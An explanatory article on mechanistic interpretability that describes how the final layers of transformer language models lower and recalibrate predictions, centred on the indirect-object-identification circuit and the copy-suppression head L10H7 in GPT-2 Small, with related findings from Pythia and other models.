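# How the final layers of language models suppress and adjust predictions

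## How a language model turns its layers' outputs into a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Almost all such models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers, with 12 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer changes a set of internal numbers, and the model computes its prediction from their values after the last layer. The last layers often lower the scores of words that earlier layers raised, rather than only raising the score of the right answer. They also change how confident the prediction is, and if a researcher switches off an earlier part of the model, they tend to partly compensate for its absence.

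Most researchers who study these effects work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They need full access to a model's internals, so most of their experiments use GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and similar models with at most a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). These models are small and old by 2026 standards. Larger transformers share the same basic design, which is a reason to expect the findings to apply to them too, but doesn't guarantee it.

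### Tokens, heads and neurons

Text enters the model as tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a long word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. Each token position carries one such vector through the layers, and each layer adds its output to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between all the layers that does no computing of its own, and most later work uses this description.

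A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that operate in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of information from their residual streams, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at its own position. Elhage and colleagues showed that the output of an attention layer is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs, so an analyst can study one head at a time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines a much-studied type, the induction head, as any head that raises the likelihood of B when A has just appeared and the text earlier contained A followed by B.

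The second part of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which consists of neurons and acts on each position separately. Each neuron has its own vector, which is the same for every text. The neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the residual stream, then multiplies its vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

Since every part only ever adds, the residual stream after the last layer is a plain sum:

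r = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here e is the embedding of the current token, and a and m are the attention and MLP outputs of each of the n layers. Each a is a sum of head outputs, and each m is a sum of neuron outputs plus a constant. A "component" is any of these terms.

As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The later layer can do that only by adding the opposite vector. Suppression therefore adds its own term to the sum of the layers' outputs, and researchers can find and measure that term.

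### From the residual stream to probabilities

After the last layer, two more operations turn the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token:

logits = U × Norm(r)

The unembedding U is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses it to give each token a score, called a logit. To compute the logit of "war", the model multiplies each entry of the normalized stream by the matching entry in the row for "war" and adds up the products, so the logit is high when the stream points in roughly the direction of that row.

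Norm is the final normalization. In GPT-2 it is a LayerNorm. As Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, set it out, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The Llama models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which drops the averaging step and the offset:

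RMSNorm(r) = g × r / s, where s is the square root of the average of the squared entries of r

Both versions divide the vector by a single number, s, which measures how large the vector is and is called the scale of the normalization.

The last step is the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

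Take the prompt "All's fair in love and", and pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens. The logits here are invented.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | 54.6 | 0.71 |
| war | 3 | 20.1 | 0.26 |
| peace | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |

(The probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The proverb ends in "war", so this imaginary model is about to make the fairly natural mistake of repeating a word that is already in the text.

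The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit in the table would leave the probabilities unchanged. "Love" leads "war" by one point, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the score of "peace". A change in a raw logit can therefore be misleading. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They first subtract the average logit from all of them, so that a component that raises every token equally gets no credit for it.

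### Crediting a component with part of a logit

The final stream is a sum, and multiplying by U respects sums. It would be convenient if the logit of "love" therefore split into one contribution per component, and it very nearly does. Write u for the row of U that belongs to "love", and suppose for the moment that the normalization does nothing except divide by s. Then

logit of "love" = (u·e)/s + (u·a₁)/s + (u·m₁)/s + … + (u·mₙ)/s

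Each term on the right is one component's direct effect on the logit of "love", which is the amount the component's own output adds, excluding any effect it has through later components. In late layers, this term is often negative. Rushing and Nanda (2024) explain in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that a component can help a prediction either by raising the right token's logit directly or by producing something that later components use, and the direct effect measures only the former.

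The embedding also contributes a term to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, where the current token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A full-sized model has the same path, and every layer adds its contribution to that path's output.

The supposition about the normalization needs justifying because of the division by s. Subtracting the average, applying the gains and adding the offset are the same fixed operations for every input, and Elhage and colleagues show that an analyst can merge them into the neighbouring matrix. But s depends on r, and r depends on every component, so removing one component changes s and rescales the contribution of every other component.

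The usual solution is to freeze s at the value it had when the model ran normally. McGrath and colleagues do this explicitly and note that it makes each layer's effect on the logits linear. With s frozen, the terms and any constant from the offset add up exactly to the logit from that run. But the split gives only an approximation of what the model would have done without a given component.

Suppose one head contributes 1 of the 4 points that "love" has, and nothing to the other two tokens. With s frozen, removing the head leaves "love" and "war" tied at 3. Now suppose the removal also makes the residual stream smaller, so that s falls by a tenth. Dividing by the smaller s raises "love" and "war" to 3.33 and "peace" to 1.11. "Love" has therefore lost two thirds of a point, rather than the full point it lost with s frozen, even though no later component changed its output.

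How much freezing the scale matters depends on the component. When Stolfo and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen neurons from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale made no significant difference to the neurons' measured effect on the model's loss (its prediction error). The approximation is therefore a decent default, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey of the field, still presents it as the standard treatment. However, the scale carries information about confidence, which freezing it discards.

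### Removing a component to see what changes

Another way to measure a component's effect is ablation, in which a researcher replaces the component's output during the run, lets the rest of the model proceed, and compares the model's new output with the old. The component's total effect is the whole change in the model's output, including any change caused by later components reacting to the replacement. McGrath and colleagues use the term "indirect effect" for the component's influence on the output through every route except the direct one.

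There are three common choices of replacement, and they do not ask quite the same question.

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros. This is simple, but it also removes the part of the output that is the same for every input. Rushing and Nanda found that it can considerably change the size of the residual stream, in which case some of the measured change is a side effect of the rescaling just described.

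Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. This removes only what was specific to the current input and keeps the constant part. Stolfo and colleagues apply it to single neurons by setting a neuron's activation to its average over a sample of ordinary text.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on another input. For the proverb, a researcher might run the model on "The committee will meet again on", save the output of one head, and substitute it for that head's output in the run on "All's fair in love and". This method has the advantage of using a vector that the component actually produces, but its results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each case. The ablated layer's direct effect fell to roughly zero on average, but individual replacements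 gave quite different results, so a single replacement on one prompt is weak evidence.

A component's total effect can be larger or smaller than its direct effect. It is often smaller, because later components can change in ways that partly offset the component's removal. McGrath and colleagues had reasonably expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a component eliminates its direct contribution to the logits and may also disrupt later components that depend on it.

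Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the last MLP, so if a last-layer neuron's total effect differs from its direct effect, the change in scale must account for the whole difference. Stolfo and colleagues concentrated on the last layer because doing so excludes interactions with other layers.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Both measures concern the finished prediction. The logit lens is a way to look at an unfinished one. It takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer k and applies the model's own last steps to it straight away:

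lens at layer k = U × Norm(rₖ)

The result is the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The technique comes from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2. It works as well as it does because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so an intermediate vector is often already close to the final format. Papers define the technique slightly differently. Barez and colleagues leave the normalization out of their formula, but Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) include it in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, as the model itself does at the end. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in words, normalizes first and takes two readings in each layer, one before attention and one before the MLP.

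Readings of this kind suggest that a prediction forms gradually. Gupta and colleagues tracked the top-ranked token through the layers of four models as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens in the language more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80 percent of those common-token guesses. Function words and punctuation tend to reach the top rank in earlier layers than nouns and verbs do. When the answer to a factual question has several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needs more layers to reach the top rank than the rest.

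Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, a modified logit lens that applies a learned correction to each layer's stream before the unembedding. The correction is there because intermediate layers may arrange information differently from the last layer, in which case the plain logit lens gives garbled readings, especially in early layers. The corrections are fitted to bring each layer's reading as close as possible to the model's final output, which *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes as compensating for the transformations of future layers. Because a tuned lens already includes the typical effect of the last layers, it tends to make those layers appear to change the prediction less than they do. The plain logit lens is cruder but does not have this particular bias.

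Neither lens shows which information the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a token may rank first at layer 10 and lose its place later. Information that later layers depend on may also never appear as a top-ranked token. Barez and colleagues object more generally that both lenses are correlational, because they recover information from the residual stream without testing whether anything downstream responds to it. If a lens ranks "love" first at a middle layer and "war" first at the end, that is good evidence that something in between changed the ranking. Identifying the component responsible requires measuring direct effects and running ablations.

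### Which layers count as late

In this literature, "late layers" usually means the last tenth to fifth of the network, which is the last one or two layers of the smallest GPT-2 and the last ten to nineteen of GPT-3. There is no agreed boundary. Stolfo and colleagues concentrate on the final layer alone, Rushing and Nanda refer to "later layers" without fixing a cut-off, and Gupta and colleagues contrast the first half of the model with the second. A result about the last MLP may not hold for a layer 60 percent of the way through the network, even if papers call both "late".

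A measurement from a larger model gives the narrower usage some support. The Jacobian lens, a newer method related to the logit lens, estimates how much a small change in an intermediate layer's stream would, on average, alter the final one. Barez and colleagues report that its readings in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. Beyond that, the readings approach the model's output, which suggests that the stream holds mostly the prediction in roughly the last twelfth of the model.

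## Attention heads that lower the score of tokens already in the text

Researchers found the best-understood case of late suppression while studying something else. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and the plausible wrong one is "John". This task, which they called indirect object identification (IOI), has since become a standard test case for interpretability methods.

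Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on this task with 100,000 sentences, generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

To find the attention heads that produce this gap, they used a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, and again on a version with three unrelated names. Then they took one head's output from the second run and sent it only to the end of the model, while every other head kept its output from the first run. The measured effect is very close to the head's direct effect, but not exactly equal to it, because later MLPs could still react to the change.

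Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, favoured the right name. (L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9. Both counts start from zero, so layer 11 is the last of the twelve.) At the end of the sentence, these heads give most of their attention weight to "Mary", and they raise the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. To check that the heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

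L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to "Mary", the correct answer, but they lower its logit by a large amount. If their output had the opposite sign, they would pass the copying test 98 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

### The circuit that picks the right name

The remaining heads in the circuit direct the name movers' attention towards "Mary". When the model processes the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Previous token heads and induction heads provide the same information in two steps. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it, and induction heads retrieve that information when "John" appears again. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") read this information and write a signal that makes the name movers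 attend less to "John".

The signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. Wang and colleagues separated them by feeding in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the position part lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the identity part lowered it only to 1.77. The model therefore relies mostly on position.

The last class, the backup name movers, consists of eight heads that have little effect unless the name movers are removed. Removing all three name movers reduced the full model's logit difference by only 5 percent.

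Wang and colleagues also removed whole classes by mean ablation from the circuit running on its own, with every other head already ablated. The intact circuit scored 2.62 in these tests. (Elsewhere they put it at 87 percent of the full model's 3.56, or about 3.1, so the comparisons between rows are more reliable than the exact values.)

| Class | Heads | Role | Logit difference without the class |
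|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about a token to the next position | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Detect that a name has appeared before | 0.60 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Detect the same thing by another route | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 0.24 |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Raise the logit of the remaining name | 2.11 |
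| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over when the name movers are missing | 0.81 (with the name movers and six of the eight removed) |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | 4.07 |

The classes depend on one another, so the numbers are not shares of a total. The name movers look unimportant in this table only because the backup heads are still in the circuit to replace them.

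In the last row, the circuit's margin in favor of the right answer is about 1.5 points larger without the negative name movers. This is puzzling because training adjusts every head to reduce prediction error, yet these two heads near the end of the model consistently make it worse at a task it can do. A search that keeps only the components that help with a task would leave them out.

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model to hedge, because confident mistakes add a lot to the training loss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still lists this hypothesis in its summary of the circuit. Wang and colleagues also found some evidence that the heads do something more general. When they gave GPT-2 Small the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row, the negative name movers also lowered the logit of the correct next token, although the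 sequences had nothing to do with names.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, solved most of the puzzle by examining L10H7 on ordinary text. They describe what the head does in three steps:

1. Prior copying: earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Attention: the head attends back to the earlier occurrence of the predicted token.
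3. Suppression: the head writes a vector that lowers the logit of that token.

The invented three-token example from the proverb shows how this can correct a mistake. Suppose the model would produce the logits 4, 3 and 1 without the head, and the head subtracts 2 from the logit for "love".

| Token | Logit without the head | Logit with the head | Probability without the head | Probability with the head |
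|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| war | 3 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| peace | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

"War" becomes the top token, even though nothing has raised its logit. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the research, that the real GPT-2 Small makes the same mistake without L10H7, continuing the proverb with "love and love".

In IOI, the token that earlier layers copy is the correct answer. The name movers in layer 9 raise the score of "Mary", which is already in the text, and the negative heads lower it as they would for any other copied token, but not enough to change the model's answer. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the negative heads were responding to the name movers by replacing the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with its value from a sentence with other names. L10H7 and L11H10 then attended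 almost equally to "Mary" and to the first "John" (the differences in attention were 0.08 and 0.0006). So the negative heads' preference for the correct name comes from the name movers. Ablating the name movers therefore leaves the negative heads with little to suppress, which is one way a model compensates for a missing component.

To see how typical this behaviour is, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions that L10H7 affected most, which account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. For each prediction, they checked whether one of the model's ten highest-scoring tokens just before the head was already in the text, whether that token was among the two the head attended to most, and whether it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Eighty percent of the sample met all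 three conditions. In one case, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowered the score of "Adobe", and the correct continuation was "passwords".

These were the cases where the head helped most, so 80 percent is not an estimate for all text. McDougall and colleagues needed other tests to measure how much of the head's behaviour the three steps explain.

### What the weights of L10H7 do

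The attention and suppression steps depend on the head's weights, which are the same for every text. McDougall and colleagues could therefore test them for the whole vocabulary, using two matrices that Elhage and colleagues introduced. The QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes as a result. If x is the (normalized) residual stream at the current position and y is the one at an earlier position, then

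attention score = x · (W_QK y)

contribution to the output = A × (W_OV y)

Here A is the weight the head gives to the earlier position, which comes from applying a softmax to the attention scores. The head's output is the sum of these contributions over all the positions it attends to. ("Q", "K", "V" and "O" stand for query, key, value and output. The query is what the head computes from x and the key is what it computes from y.)

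Both tests need a vector that represents a token's identity in the middle of the model. For this, GPT-2 Small appears to rely more on the output of its first MLP than on the token's embedding. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after that MLP, the model's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore used m(t), the first MLP's output for token t, computed without information from other tokens.

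The test of the OV circuit asks what happens to the logit of every token v if the head attends only to token t. With u(v) for the row of the unembedding that belongs to v, the answer, apart from the final scaling, is

effect on v = u(v) · (W_OV m(t))

A head that copies tokens should have large positive values where v and t are the same token, and a head that suppresses them should have large negative values there. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, t was among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most when it attended to t. Ten is a strict cut-off for so large a vocabulary. The largest exceptions are mostly function words, such as "of", "the" and "their". On real text, when L10H7 gave an earlier token more than a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 percent of cases.

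The test of the QK circuit supposes that the residual stream at the current position contains only a prediction of v, and asks which earlier token t would attract the head's attention:

attention score for t = u(v) · (W_QK m(t))

For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, the token with the highest attention score was the same token the model was predicting. If the model is predicting "love", for example, the head attends to "love" more strongly than it would to any other token.

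GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so this result could also arise if the head were only matching identical tokens. In the proverb, such a head would attend to an earlier "and", the current token, instead of "love". McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the prediction, u(v), with the current token's identity, m(v). The match was much weaker, which is good evidence that L10H7 responds to what the model is about to predict.

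L10H7's output vector depends on which token the head attends to, unlike late neurons that lower the scores of whole groups of tokens, each of whose output vectors always points along the same line.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

Real residual streams contain much more than one clean prediction, so we can't determine from the weights alone how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues estimated this using copy suppression-preserving ablation. This method removes everything the head does except the behaviour that the three steps predict, whereas an ordinary ablation would remove that too. They then measured how close the model's output stayed to the original.

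The procedure works as follows at each position in the text:

1. Split the head's output into the contributions from each earlier token.
2. Rank the earlier tokens by how strongly the model predicts each of them as the next token, according to the logit lens just before the head. Keep the contributions from the top 5 percent and replace the others with their averages. This is the QK restriction.
3. Reduce each remaining contribution to the part that lies along the unembedding vector of the token it came from, and keep that part only if it lowers the token's logit. This is the OV restriction.
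4. Use the result as the head's direct contribution to the logits, and compare the new probabilities with the original ones.

At the end of "All's fair in love and", the ablation keeps only one effect of the head's attention to "love", the decrease in the logit of "love". It would remove any direct increase the head made to the logit of "war".

The comparison uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

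D(P, Q) = sum of P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i)) over all tokens i

P is the original distribution and Q the new one, and the divergence is zero when they are identical. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over OpenWebText and compared it with the divergence from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − (average D, keeping only copy suppression) / (average D, mean ablation)

With both restrictions, copy suppression explained 76.9 percent of L10H7's effect. The OV restriction alone gave 81.1 percent and the QK restriction alone gave 95.2 percent, so most of the loss comes from simplifying the head's output, and little comes from ignoring the tokens that the model is not predicting. In the 1 percent of predictions that depend most on the head, copy suppression explained 88.1 percent of the effect.

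Few components of any language model have been described this accurately. An earlier attempt on an induction head offers a rough comparison, though it used a two-layer toy model and a different measure. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the head's attention scores with a simple rule. This recovered about 65 percent of the head's effect on the loss, and a slightly more complicated rule recovered about 75 percent.

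### What the 76.9 percent leaves out

The finding that copy suppression explains 76.9 percent of L10H7's effect is based on KL divergence, so it doesn't mean that copy suppression provides 76.9 percent of what the head adds to the logits. In the proverb example, removing the head changes the probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.45. A weaker version of the head that subtracts 1 from the logit for "love" instead of 2 makes half of the head's change and fails to correct the mistake, because it leaves "love" and "war" tied. Its divergence from the original is only 0.11, however, so the formula gives an "effect explained" of 76 percent. Small divergences grow roughly with the square of the change in logits, so the formula overstates how much of that change a partial explanation accounts for.

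The KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the correct token has a tiny probability and the head halves it, the divergence hardly changes, but the model's loss on that prediction rises by 0.69. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test using loss. Copy suppression accounted for 82 percent of the head's net effect, but only 45 percent when every change in loss was counted by its size, whether good or bad. The first figure is higher because improvements and harms cancel out in a net effect, and L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. This is normal for heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small, most of which directly worsen more than a quarter of predictions.

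The test is also less specific than one would like. L10H7 had the highest score of any head in layers 9 to 11, but the restrictions also preserved more than 50 percent of the effect of many other heads, including heads not regarded as copy suppressors. Roughly 50 percent is therefore a better baseline than zero for judging L10H7's score of 76.9 percent.

The largest gap is that the ablation doesn't explain why "love" receives a large share of the head's attention in one sentence and a small share in another, because it uses the head's real attention weights for the contributions it keeps. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues left the head's output alone but recalculated its attention to each token using only the component of the residual stream that predicts that token. This preserved 25 percent of the effect. They raised it to 61 percent by including closely related tokens and fitting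 a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary.

Something else in the residual stream therefore affects where L10H7 attends, and the researchers don't know what it is. They call this the main limitation of the work in their post, and admit they long believed the prediction was the main input because they had only run experiments that made it look that way. The unknown input probably isn't evidence of a second, unrelated function. In 39 of the 57 worst failures among 6,000 predictions, the head attended most to a capitalized word, and many of these look like copy suppression of names that the calculation failed to detect.

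In 42 percent of the strong-attention cases in real text, the token the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the same word. For example, attending to "prisons" lowered the score of "prison" more than that of "prisons", and attending to "keley", the end of "Berkeley", most lowered the score of the single-token version of the whole name. The OV restriction keeps only what lies along the attended token's own vector, so it probably discards some genuine copy suppression.

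### The same heads in other tasks

If L10H7 lowers the score of whichever copied token the model is about to predict, it should lower the score of the correct answer in any task where copying is correct. One such task is continuing a repeated sequence, where an induction head raises the score of "Obama" after a second "Barack". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also reported heads with the opposite effect, which it called "anti-copying prefix search" heads. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads and argue that they are copy suppressors. Once an earlier induction head has predicted "Obama", the token is both predicted and present in the text, so a copy suppressor would lower its score.

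They tested this by measuring, in several models, how much each head lowered the score of the correct name in IOI and of the correct continuation of repeated random tokens. Among heads that lowered both, the two effects were strongly correlated, and L10H7 had the largest effect of any GPT-2 Small head on each task. Since random tokens have no names or grammar, a mechanism specific to IOI could not explain the correlation.

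*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found the same two heads when studying how models handle false statements. It used prompts that first state that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then ask the model to complete the same sentence. L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 33 and 37 percent of all the head contributions that favoured the true answer over the false one. Both heads do this by attending to "Indonesian" and lowering its logit, rather than by helping the model recall facts.

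These heads may suppress false statements in particular or copied tokens in general. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two hypotheses by also giving the models prompts that state the truth. Strengthening the heads then suppressed the correct answer too, which fits general copy suppression and is hard to explain if the heads suppress only false statements. Although strengthening them would help when the context is wrong, it would also suppress correct answers when the context is right, so it would be a poor way to make a model more truthful. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the heads' effect depended more on the subject of the question than it did in GPT-2, so the suppression may be less general in larger models.

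Copying doesn't always trigger suppression. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared IOI with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the right answer in both tasks is a copied word, but the negative mover head was active only in IOI. McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict when, or how strongly, a head will suppress a copied token, and a fuller theory would have to explain cases like this.

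### Effects on confidence

Most attention heads make a model's predictions more concentrated. L10H7 has the opposite effect. McDougall and colleagues measured this using entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

entropy = −(sum of p(i) × ln p(i) over all tokens i)

A comparison of the entropy of the model's final prediction with and without each head's direct contribution showed that L10H7 raised entropy more than any other head. Two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also stood out.

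In the proverb example, subtracting 2 from the score of "love" raises entropy from 0.71 to 0.83, but subtracting 4 would reduce it to 0.52, leaving "war" with 84 percent of the probability. The measured increase in entropy therefore suggests that L10H7 usually narrows the gap between the top token and its rivals without pushing the top token far below them.

Lowering a model's confidence is only useful if the model was overconfident. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it assigns a probability of 70 percent. McDougall and colleagues constructed a measure of overconfidence that is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads increased overconfidence, but L10H7 reduced it more than any other head did. McDougall and colleagues also write that removing L10H7's direct effect makes the model underconfident. They probably reversed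 the direction, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

### Why training might produce such heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative, for why a model would copy a token in one layer and then use a whole attention head to undo some of the copying in the next.

One theory is that negative heads form because they reduce overconfidence. Raising a token's probability from 99 to 99.9 percent reduces the loss by only 0.009 if the token is right. If it is wrong, the loss rises by 2.3, because the other tokens have a tenth of the probability they had before. A head that restrains very confident predictions could therefore lower the average loss. The entropy and calibration results fit this theory, but they would also fit a head that formed for some other reason and reduced overconfidence as a side effect.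 It also isn't obvious why a general remedy for overconfidence would act only on tokens already in the text.

According to another theory, the heads correct naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear once they have appeared, so early heads may learn to copy them fairly indiscriminately. A later head can then handle the exceptions, such as the end of the proverb. The theory also explains why L10H7 barely suppresses function words. Seeing "of" in a text says little about whether "of" comes next, so there is no copying to correct. (The other theories can explain this as well, because function words in GPT-2 Small tend to have small unembedding vectors and so are less likely to receive excessive scores.)

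The remaining theory is that negative heads cancel a side effect of using the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. In a model that does this, the current token's embedding points in the direction that raises its own logit, so the residual stream starts out predicting that the token will repeat, as in "and and". The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and a set of GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, all of which share the matrix. The Pythia models have separate matrices but still contain weaker copy suppressors, so sharing the matrix may strengthen the effect but can't be necessary for it.

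If the naive copying theory is right, copying should develop before suppression or together with it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested the order using saved versions of three Pythia models from different points in training. Early in training, these models prefer the wrong name in IOI sentences. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 32 percent of sentences, even though its predictions on ordinary text were still improving.

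Part of the cause was a set of heads that copied the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the logit difference improved by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model. When they changed the information the heads read at the name's first occurrence so that it carried the other name, the heads' contribution shifted towards that other name, as expected if they copy whatever name they read.

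Meanwhile, the head that would later suppress the repeated name was almost inactive. In the smallest of the three models, this head (L8H9) gave less than 1 percent of its attention to the second mention of the name at step 2,000 and lowered the name's score by only 0.03. At step 3,000, the figures were 85 percent and 1.34, and by the end of training they were 93 percent and 6.22. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about a third of the way to its value in the finished model. In the other two models, the same change moved it 68 and 41 percent of the way.

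This is the strongest evidence so far for the naive copying theory, because it shows that harmful copying exists before the suppressing head develops. It doesn't prove that the copying caused the suppression. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the two could appear in this order because the training data makes copying useful before suppression, and that testing this would require interfering with the copying during training.

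Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that copy suppression heads appear on the same timescale as name movers, after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. This finding is compatible with the sequence that Dahiya and Blondin describe. A thousand training steps in Pythia cover about 2 billion tokens, so the whole sequence fits inside that window.

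The results in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) fit the theory less well. The paper studies tiny models trained only to sort lists of numbers, in which a copying head and a suppressing head operate in the same layer. The suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output, so it can't be responding to mistakes in it. Instead, it seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's result. This is not quite copy suppression as defined for L10H7, because an earlier prediction doesn't trigger it, but it suggests that training can produce opposed heads even where no earlier layer needs correcting.

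None of this establishes why L10H7 exists. McDougall and colleagues note that a head may form for reasons other than those that make it useful in the finished model.

### Other models

McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that had the strongest effect against the right answer in IOI. So copy suppression occurs in more than one model, although they didn't repeat the full ablation on GPT-2 Medium.

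In Pythia, the effect on IOI is reversed. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads help these models by lowering the score of the wrong name. Both names already have high scores when the residual stream reaches those heads, and the heads act more strongly on the name that appears more often, which is "John". Dahiya and Blondin's suppressing heads also help, since mean-ablating the main one lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 points in their three models. A head is therefore called "negative" because it lowers a token's logit, whether or not it helps with a task.

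These heads are also not especially late. The ones that Dahiya and Blondin identified are in layer 8 of a 12-layer model, layer 12 of a 24-layer model and layer 11 of a 16-layer model, counting from zero, so the second is near the middle of its model. They attend to the repeated name and lower its logit. The distinctive feature of L10H7 is that it attends to a token because earlier layers predict it, and the experiments don't show this for Dahiya and Blondin's heads.

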